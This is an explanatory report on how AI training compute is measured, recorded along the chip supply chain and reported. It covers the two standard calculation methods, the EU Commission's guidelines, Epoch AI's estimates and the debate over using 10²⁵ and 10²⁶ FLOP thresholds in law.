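# Tracking and reporting AI compute: what is measured, by whom, and where the NIST AI Risk Management Framework fits

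## What AI compute is and who already holds records of it

Compute is short for computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it alongside data and algorithms as one of the three technical inputs to an AI model. The word can mean hardware, which includes chips and the servers and data centres that hold them, or the amount of calculation that hardware performs for a particular job, such as producing a new model. A government can measure a country's hardware by counting its advanced chips, but it can't work out from that count how much calculation went into one model, because the chips may have spent most of their time on other jobs.

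Much of this information already exists among the companies that design, ship, rent out and use the chips, though it is scattered. Governments receive some of it through export controls and laws that require developers to report on large models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, released its *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary, general guidance on AI risk for organisations. The framework sets no compute threshold, meaning a number of operations above which a legal duty applies, and does not require anyone to report compute figures to NIST.

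### Operations, and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on numbers that can have a fractional part. One addition counts as one FLOP, and so does one multiplication. (The convention gets untidier after that: Netlib's *Terms*, a reference slide, counts a division as four and a logarithm as eight.)

FLOP is the number of floating-point operations performed, and FLOP/s is the number that a chip or group of chips can perform per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares FLOP to the distance a car travels and FLOP/s to its speed. A car travels as far in one hour at 100 kilometres an hour as in two hours at 50. Similarly, a small group of chips running for a year can perform the same total number of operations as a large group running for a month.

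The abbreviations are easy to confuse because some writers use "FLOPs" for a total, while engineers often use "FLOPS" for a speed. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) recommends FLOP for the quantity and FLOP/s for the speed. For legal texts, he prefers the word "operations", since developers may not always train models with floating-point numbers.

A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, used both quantities. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster right at that threshold would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed. Real clusters take longer because their chips never run at full speed the whole time.

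### Training a model and running it

A model learns from data during training, when a computer works through a very large dataset and adjusts the model's internal numbers. The first and broadest stage is pre-training. Developers then improve the model with further stages such as fine-tuning, which uses narrower data. Laws differ on which of these stages count towards "training compute".

Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. A single request needs a tiny fraction of the compute used for training, but a popular model handles so many requests that their total compute over its lifetime can be many times that of training. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI compute was already going to inference.

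The balance varies by company and by year. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts OpenAI's 2025 split at about half research and training and half inference, with a larger share for research and training in 2024. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments and other research, and only a minority to the final training runs of released models. The size of a company's chip fleet therefore gives only an upper limit, and probably a very loose one, on the compute used to train its latest model.

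### Chips, clusters and who owns them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. It performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so one H100 would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Developers therefore link thousands of chips with fast networking to form a cluster, which works as a single system. A cluster usually sits inside one data centre, and a data centre may hold several clusters, along with ordinary servers not used for AI.

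A developer can own and operate its cluster ("on-premise" hardware) or rent one from a cloud provider, and both arrangements are common among the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own huge numbers of chips, but each lab gets only some of them. Google's chips, for example, also serve its other products and its cloud customers. SpaceX develops models and has also begun to rent out data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

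Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. After adjusting for the speed of different chips, Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the AI compute it could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. For record-keeping, renting differs from owning mainly in how many parties know what happened. A cloud provider knows which customer had which machines and for how long, while the customer knows what it ran on them. When a developer uses its own data centre, one company has all of this information.

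### One chip's path, and the records along it

An Nvidia chip bound for a data centre outside the United States is designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. TSMC knows how many chips it has made and for which designer. Some of that information now reaches the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a rule requiring chip factories to send BIS quarterly reports on the identity and background of certain designers that buy from them.

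Nvidia then sells the chip, and its sales records identify the first buyer. Outsiders have far less information. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, and Epoch AI has to divide that half among named companies using analysts' estimates.

Some customers buy straight from Nvidia. Others buy from a server builder such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, or from a reseller that got its stock from a distributor. Each sale leaves a purchase order and an invoice. An export leaves a good deal more:

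- the export licence, or the paperwork for an exception to the licence requirement;
- a statement of who will use the chips and for what;
- an electronic filing that the exporter or its freight forwarder must make before the goods leave, which BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can see but the public cannot;
- the carrier's tracking data and its air waybill or bill of lading, which describe the shipment and the parties to it;
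- a receiving report from the warehouse at the other end.

Chips become harder to trace once they reach resellers. A few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply a scattered network of small firms around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it means to divert them. BIS guidance also forbids "self-blinding", or deliberately staying ignorant, and obliges sellers to ask questions when they see suspicious signs in a transaction. US export law still applies to a chip once a foreign company owns it, but in practice an investigator who wants to trace it further needs that company's books and probably its government's cooperation.

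Once a chip arrives where it should, the data centre's operator can list it by rack and serial number in an equipment database, and that list is the best evidence of where the chip is today. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general US recordkeeping rule for exports does not cover inventory logs. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" are an exception and must keep such logs and report twice a year. For all others, BIS has licence applications and export filings, which add up to a running total of what exporters shipped, including servers that have since left the data centre.

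The developer comes last, and only it has the full details of the model the chip helped train. Researchers used to publish the number of operations with their results. Heim notes that this has become less common, probably for competitive reasons, so public figures for many recent models are outsiders' estimates.

No one combines all these records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS build a central registry of serial numbers and owners. They rate document checks low for effectiveness because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

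### Why governments might track compute at all

Sastry and colleagues base their general case on a contrast between compute and the other things that go into AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that people can copy at almost no cost once they are public. For example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip is a physical object. While one user's job occupies it, nobody else can use the same capacity, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off.

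Chips are also easy to count, and each has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. An analyst can therefore add up the capacity of a fleet, which isn't possible with the talent of a research team.

Few firms make AI chips. Sastry and colleagues report that Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips and that TSMC manufactured the large majority of advanced AI chips. Those figures come mostly from 2020 to 2023 and are now dated, but there are still few suppliers. Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon.

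Large training runs need many chips at once, along with the power and cooling to run them. A data centre of the kind that trained GPT-4 probably drew more than 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 sites of that class existed in 2023. Demand has grown a lot since. OpenAI's reported capacity across all its sites reached about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compares this to the power used by 1.5 million American homes.

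Sastry and colleagues write in their summary that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". That seems fair for a hall full of chips, but it is a better argument for tracking hardware than for tracking what people do with it. They grant later in the paper that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. To identify them, the owner would have to monitor how customers use the machines, which raises privacy concerns, and separate AI jobs from everything else the site runs. They add in a footnote that methods for measuring training compute are not yet fully standardised. They also accept that some specialised models could be dangerous with very little compute, and a system that tracks only large clusters would miss those.

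### Reports, records and guidance

People often discuss three kinds of document together under the heading of compute reporting, although they have different subjects and different readers.

| | What it is about | Who writes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a model's training | One model: the operations used to train it, and often its safety tests | The developer | A regulator, where a law requires the report |
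| Chip record | Hardware: quantity, serial number, buyer, destination | Sellers, shippers and data-centre operators | Mostly the company's own files; BIS for exports |
| Voluntary risk management guidance | How an organisation should handle AI risk in general | NIST, in the case of the AI RMF | Any organisation that chooses to use it |

One kind of record cannot replace another. Complete export papers for 10,000 chips do not show which models those chips trained, though they can help an auditor judge whether a developer's declared total is plausible. An organisation can follow the AI RMF closely without outsiders learning that it owns any chips.

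The US agencies have separate jobs too. BIS administers and enforces export controls, so it works with chip records. NIST does research, testing and standards work, and is revising the AI RMF, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page at NIST's AI resource centre. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that works with AI developers on testing.

CAISI recently changed its name to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the title of its NIST web page. Older documents about CAISI concern the same body. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The AI RMF has kept its title, even on the NIST topic page now headed "Super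 intelligence". In November 2026 the centre asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

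## How training compute is calculated

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations used to produce a model, counted under a stated rule about which stages to include. Engineers have two standard ways of calculating the total, which usually give fairly similar results for an ordinary training run. The choice of rule causes more trouble, because two people with the same project records can report quite different figures if only one of them includes, for example, the compute used to generate the training data.

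### Counting from the model's design

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each token, a standard ("dense") model uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. This step is the forward pass, and it produces the model's prediction. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. That costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or four operations per parameter. Two plus four makes six, hence the usual formula:

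training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Text that the model reads twice counts twice.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives several worked examples with unnamed models. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but took more compute, about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens.

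Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula counts only the parameters active for each token, as Heim and three co-authors explain in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The formula also omits the compute used to relate each token to the others around it, which grows with the length of the text. This is normally a small part of the total, but Heim and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula if models are ever trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The European Commission's test for when the short formula is safe to use seems to be misstated. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. A model with a billion parameters would pass even with an input of a billion tokens,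 so the test excludes nothing in practice. The 2020 scaling-laws paper that the Commission cites for the formula instead compares input length with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the number of parameters.

For small models, the formula can err in the other direction and overestimate compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its model database, counts operations layer by layer for the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That model had 213 million parameters, so the formula gives 426 million operations per token in the forward pass, while Epoch AI's count is 310 million. The difference comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which hold about 62 million parameters but require no arithmetic to look up an entry. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, such tables have little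 effect on the estimate.

### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method requires no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet. It depends on the number format, because halving the bits per number typically doubles the operations a chip can do per second. If the developer adds chips partway through training, it can apply the formula to each period separately and add the results.

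Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%, and Heim and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. The compute estimate is proportional to utilisation, so a developer that assumes 50% when the truth is 25% will report double the real figure.

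One of the European Commission's own examples may overestimate training compute. For a model with one billion parameters and 370,000 hours of H100 time, the Commission assumed 50% utilisation and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the design formula, a model of that size would have to train on about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model on the list. It seems likelier that the chips ran far below 50% utilisation or spent some of those hours on other work.

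### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It is no longer anywhere near the frontier, but Meta published the inputs to both calculations, which makes it a good test case. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. With utilisation at 40%:

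(30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Other evidence supports these inputs. Heim and colleagues also get 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the short formula, and they give the size of the training cluster as 16,384 H100s. That many chips would take about 78 days to accumulate 30.84 million chip-hours, which fits the two to four months they describe as usual for a leading model. The European Commission uses the same peak speed for the H100. The 40% is the least certain input, a round number in the middle of the typical range.

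The hardware result is about 16% higher. Nearly half of the gap comes from long texts. Llama trained mostly on examples of about 8,000 tokens, but around 5% of its training used texts of 131,000 tokens, for which the short formula leaves out a lot of computation. Heim and colleagues' correction for this raises the design-based count to 4.06 × 10²⁵. Utilisation could account for the rest, since a value of 37% would lower the hardware figure to match. The hardware figure may also include hours when the chips were idle or restarting. Breakdowns probably explain little of the gap. A chip failed roughly every three hours during the Llama 3 runs, but the study cites an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

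The 16% gap is smaller than usual. Heim and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's data and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, though the size of the difference varied widely. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which for Llama is 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Heim and colleagues would choose the hardware method if a regulator wanted only one figure, because it covers every kind of training technique and doesn't require the developer to reveal its model's design. Epoch AI prefers the other method, because an outsider usually has to guess the utilisation. Both choices make sense, since a developer can read utilisation off its own logs, while a researcher with a published parameter count and token count doesn't need to guess it.

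### The European Commission's rules

The European Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They contain both formulas, though a developer may use any other method. The developer's figure must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's own best judgement. The Commission also expects the developer to document its assumptions and uncertainties.

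A developer that reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have used anything from 2.7 to 4.9 × 10²⁵, and either of the Llama figures would be acceptable. The two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than this margin, so some developers could follow both formulas and get answers further apart than the rules allow. A company with full logs should get closer results than that comparison did with public data.

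The European Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For most general-purpose models, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes that it is among the most advanced and places extra duties on its developer, the Commission uses a broader "cumulative" total. This covers all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The same model can thus have two correct figures. The Commission says a complete list of what belongs in the cumulative total isn't feasible, but it does settle these cases:

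| Computation | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Earlier training of existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
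| Training a reward model, which scores the new model's answers | No |
| Experiments that help only through what researchers learn from them | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Repeating operations to save memory | No |

"Weights" here means a trained model's parameters, and synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produced.

### Hard cases

Under the European Commission's test, a company that fine-tunes another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the new training used more than a third of the original model's compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is in the EU AI Act's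 most advanced class, and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

Fine-tuning rarely uses anywhere near this much compute. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 405B model on Llama 3.1 405B, and one stage trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. Heim and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the original training compute. The model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Heim and colleagues warn that techniques like this, which use little compute, can greatly improve abilities that matter for safety. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its one-third test and calls the test mainly forward-looking.

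Training compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training then strengthens whatever worked. The attempts may use most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that taught itself the board game Go, is an extreme case. Heim and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the work. They would count the search as training compute because its results depended on the model's state at the time and would be of little use for training a different model.

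The European Commission doesn't explicitly mention these attempts. They clearly contribute to capabilities, so they belong in the cumulative total. It is debatable whether they contribute "directly" to parameter updates, as the narrower definition requires.

The same arithmetic applies to synthetic data. If a model generates 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Generating text takes only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token. If the answers are equally long and the model is trained on its own answers, it generates ten tokens for every one the developer keeps. Each kept token therefore takes 20 operations per parameter to produce and another six to train on. Counting only the six would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

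Heim and colleagues would rather exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data from the total. They compare synthetic data to text written by people, which any developer could reuse, and note that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset a model generated. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total. Because the Commission distinguishes between private and public data, a developer can apparently remove the compute used to generate a dataset from its total by publishing the dataset.

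A failed training run doesn't count toward a model's training compute if the developer keeps only the lessons from it. If the developer saves a copy of the weights and later builds on it, the compute used to produce that copy counts. The excluded compute can be very large, as Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 research compute suggests. The exclusion also complicates the hardware method, because a developer can't simply use its cluster's total for the year and has to know which jobs contributed to the finished model.

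In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. A student could owe much of its ability to a teacher that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and still have a training compute total far below 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer would count the compute used to train the student and, if the data is private, to generate the teacher's answers, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Heim and colleagues also leave out the teacher's training. They considered including it but found no reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's compute to assign to a student.

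Merging models can lead to double counting. For example, a developer might train a base model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, use another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to make each of two specialised versions, and then average the two versions' weights into one model. Counting each version in full, including the base model, gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the developer used 3.4 × 10²⁵. Heim and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once. The European Commission says only that the total should include the compute used to produce the merged weights.

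Heim and colleagues differ more clearly from the Commission on how to count a model that a developer assembles from existing ones, for example ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each combined as a mixture of experts. Under the Commission's rule for existing weights, the total is at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10²⁵ FLOP, because they argue that combining models mostly pools abilities the models already have. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way, though they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

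The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Heim and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that with the same number of operations, a model trained on 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained on 16-bit numbers. The format still matters in the hardware method, because the calculation has to use the hardware's peak speed for that format.

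They also discuss BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with steps that use much less energy, and suggest that the factor of six in the standard formula could fall to about 0.16. But they derive that number from energy use rather than from a count of operations, so it would be hard to reconcile with a rule that treats all operations alike.

A computer short of memory may discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If it repeats the entire forward pass, the total rises from six operations per parameter per token to eight, an increase of a third that does not make the model more capable. The design formula excludes this repeated work. Whether the hardware method counts it depends on how the developer measures utilisation. One common measure compares the tokens processed per second with the most the chips could process for that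 model, and it excludes repeated work. A measure of every operation the chips performed would include it, so the developer would have to subtract it.

### Estimating figures that developers don't publish

Epoch AI maintains the largest public database of this kind. It covered more than 3,700 machine learning models as of its 24 November 2026 update, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. If a developer has published a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that number. Otherwise it uses whichever of the two standard methods the available facts allow.

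Epoch AI often has to fill gaps with assumptions. OpenAI disclosed that training a 2020 image model took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip, but did not give the number format or the utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

When there is too little information about a model for other methods, Epoch AI may estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. It collects results from many benchmarks for models whose compute is known, and fits a curve to each benchmark showing how scores rise with compute. It can then read off the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores. To check the curves, it holds back some of the results and sees whether the estimates stay reasonable. It also considers what hardware the developer probably had.

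Estimating compute from benchmark scores only works if the undisclosed model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI limited the comparison to models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. A developer with much better methods, or one that relied heavily on distillation, would get high scores from less compute, so the estimate would be too high. Epoch AI also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

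Epoch AI gives its entries one of three confidence labels, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Label | Range | What an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ |

GPT-4 is in the speculative group because Epoch AI had to infer its hardware and training time from second-hand reports. The label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure can be more certain than the label suggests. Figures that developers report directly also count as "confident", and many of those must be accurate to well within a factor of three. Still, the labels' ranges are far wider than the Commission's 30%. Even with the best label,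 an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP isn't precise enough to show whether a model passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI's totals also follow a different rule from the Commission's. They include the training of any base model that a developer built on, but Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column. A large amount of reinforcement learning may not appear anywhere if the developer hasn't described it. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was the only company with specialised reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided up its compute.

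The database is also a selective sample. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used a subset that Epoch AI calls "notable" models. A model qualifies by meeting a criterion such as more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million or more than a million monthly users. In April 2025 the estimates showed about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning think forecasts from this subset are probably too low, especially for models well below the frontier. They also excluded 2024 from their trend because the database lags new releases by a few months and that year's entries were probably incomplete.

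## Why laws use a compute threshold, and where the argument is weak

Training compute measures what went into a model, while a regulator mostly cares about what the model could do. Laws treat the first as a stand-in for the second on the strength of a four-step argument:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
2. More capable models can do more harm.
3. A developer can estimate training compute before it releases a model, and even before training begins.
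4. Training compute is therefore a usable first filter for choosing which models deserve closer scrutiny.

The main arguments for and against thresholds date from 2024. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds while calling training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They would use a threshold to identify which developers must notify a regulator, test their models and assess the dangers, and would then base most of the safety measures on the test results. Regulators in other fields also start with cheap tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, takes much the same position and describes the threshold as a filter and a trigger.

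Hooker (2024) argues against the existing thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, wrote before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Some of their disagreement looks different now.

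### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

Hooker objects that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over a larger or smaller number. The European Commission has given a partial reason. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, quotes the Commission as saying that the capabilities of models above 10²⁵ "are not yet well enough understood". That is a good reason to study very large models, but it would equally justify a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴.

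The thresholds are easier to understand when compared with the largest models of the time. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU set its threshold at the bottom of that range, which covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The 2023 US executive order set its threshold at the top, roughly five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, so it applied only to future models. A much lower threshold would have covered many more models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article, only two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the article was written.

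Cost was another reason to set thresholds high. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶, using a price they admit was optimistic. Few universities or small companies could spend that much on one model.

Researchers had not found that danger begins at either threshold. Both were set around the frontier of the time, which has since moved. The compute behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. If that growth had continued to December 2026, the frontier range would now start at about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above both thresholds. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as targeting whichever models are the most advanced at the time, which would mean raising the EU threshold as the frontier rises.

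### Does more compute still mean more capability?

The evidence for the first step starts with scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's loss (its error when predicting text it has not seen) falls as training compute increases. Performance on practical tasks usually improves as loss falls, but much less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the ability then seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring. This may not matter much to a regulator, since an attack that almost works has very different consequences from one that works.

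Hooker objects that small models now routinely beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with eight billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores from models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they seem, because they measure size in parameters, while a threshold counts operations. A small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text, as the European Commission's 600-million-parameter example did.

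The leaderboard trend is real, but it compares newer models with older ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, acknowledges that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones but notes that the leading language models at any one time had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If that still holds, a threshold can identify the developers likely to reach a new capability first. It is much worse at identifying those who reach it later with better methods and less compute.

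The faster algorithms improve, the sooner other developers can match a model's abilities with less compute. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites research finding that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold in about 30 months. A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would need little more than 10²⁴ in December 2026, well below the EU's threshold.

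More recent experiments suggest a slower rate, at least for small models and public methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, and the model in the last example would still need about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and they could not test anything the leading companies keep secret.

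Heim and Koessler think efficiency gains could justify moving thresholds down or up. Lowering a threshold keeps it at the same level of ability as efficiency improves, but it also covers a growing number of small developers and gives the regulator more files to read. Raising it could make sense because society may learn to cope with a given level of ability, for instance by using the same models for defence, and that level would then need less attention.

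Reinforcement learning has done more to weaken the 2024 case. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They also thought later training stages were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their losses after pre-training were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Counting only pre-training compute would probably have missed most of what made o3 better.

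Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, driven by reasoning models. The EU's cumulative total captures this progress better than a count of pre-training compute alone, because it includes reinforcement learning. But Heim and Koessler pointed out that the scaling laws describe pre-training compute, so they can't be used to infer a model's ability from a total that mixes training stages.

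### What the fall in OpenAI's loss shows

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

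Whether fixed thresholds remain useful depends more on the cause of the improvement than on its speed. If OpenAI used far more compute, its models moved further above the legal thresholds, which worked as intended. If the improvement came from better methods, other developers may soon build equally strong models with less compute, and the thresholds are going out of date faster than expected in 2024. METR's chart can't distinguish between these explanations because it plots loss against release date, not training compute.

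A LessWrong forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration had a mixture of causes. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pre-training, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and ran several larger training runs in quick succession. The user doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that other explanations need to improve on it. It fits the timing and, if true, would mean that part of the acceleration was a one-off.

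The data also come from one company and one kind of text. They are good evidence that pre-training at OpenAI improved abruptly in 2026, but they don't show that 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ is now the wrong number. They don't cover developers using less compute than that, who are the ones a fixed threshold could miss.

### Compute spent after release

A developer can also improve a model's answers by using more compute each time it runs. The model might reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best one, and neither adds to training compute. The Institute for Law & AI's article reports that many techniques applied after pre-training, including better prompting, can raise ability as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that some match more than a twentyfold increase. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, which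 is above the EU's threshold.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a threat to the whole approach, though it notes that techniques for using extra compute tend to reach a plateau and that getting past one takes substantial research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its normal running compute might therefore waste most of it. But the paper also includes a chart of results on a reasoning benchmark where performance did not plateau as compute rose by a factor of 10,000.

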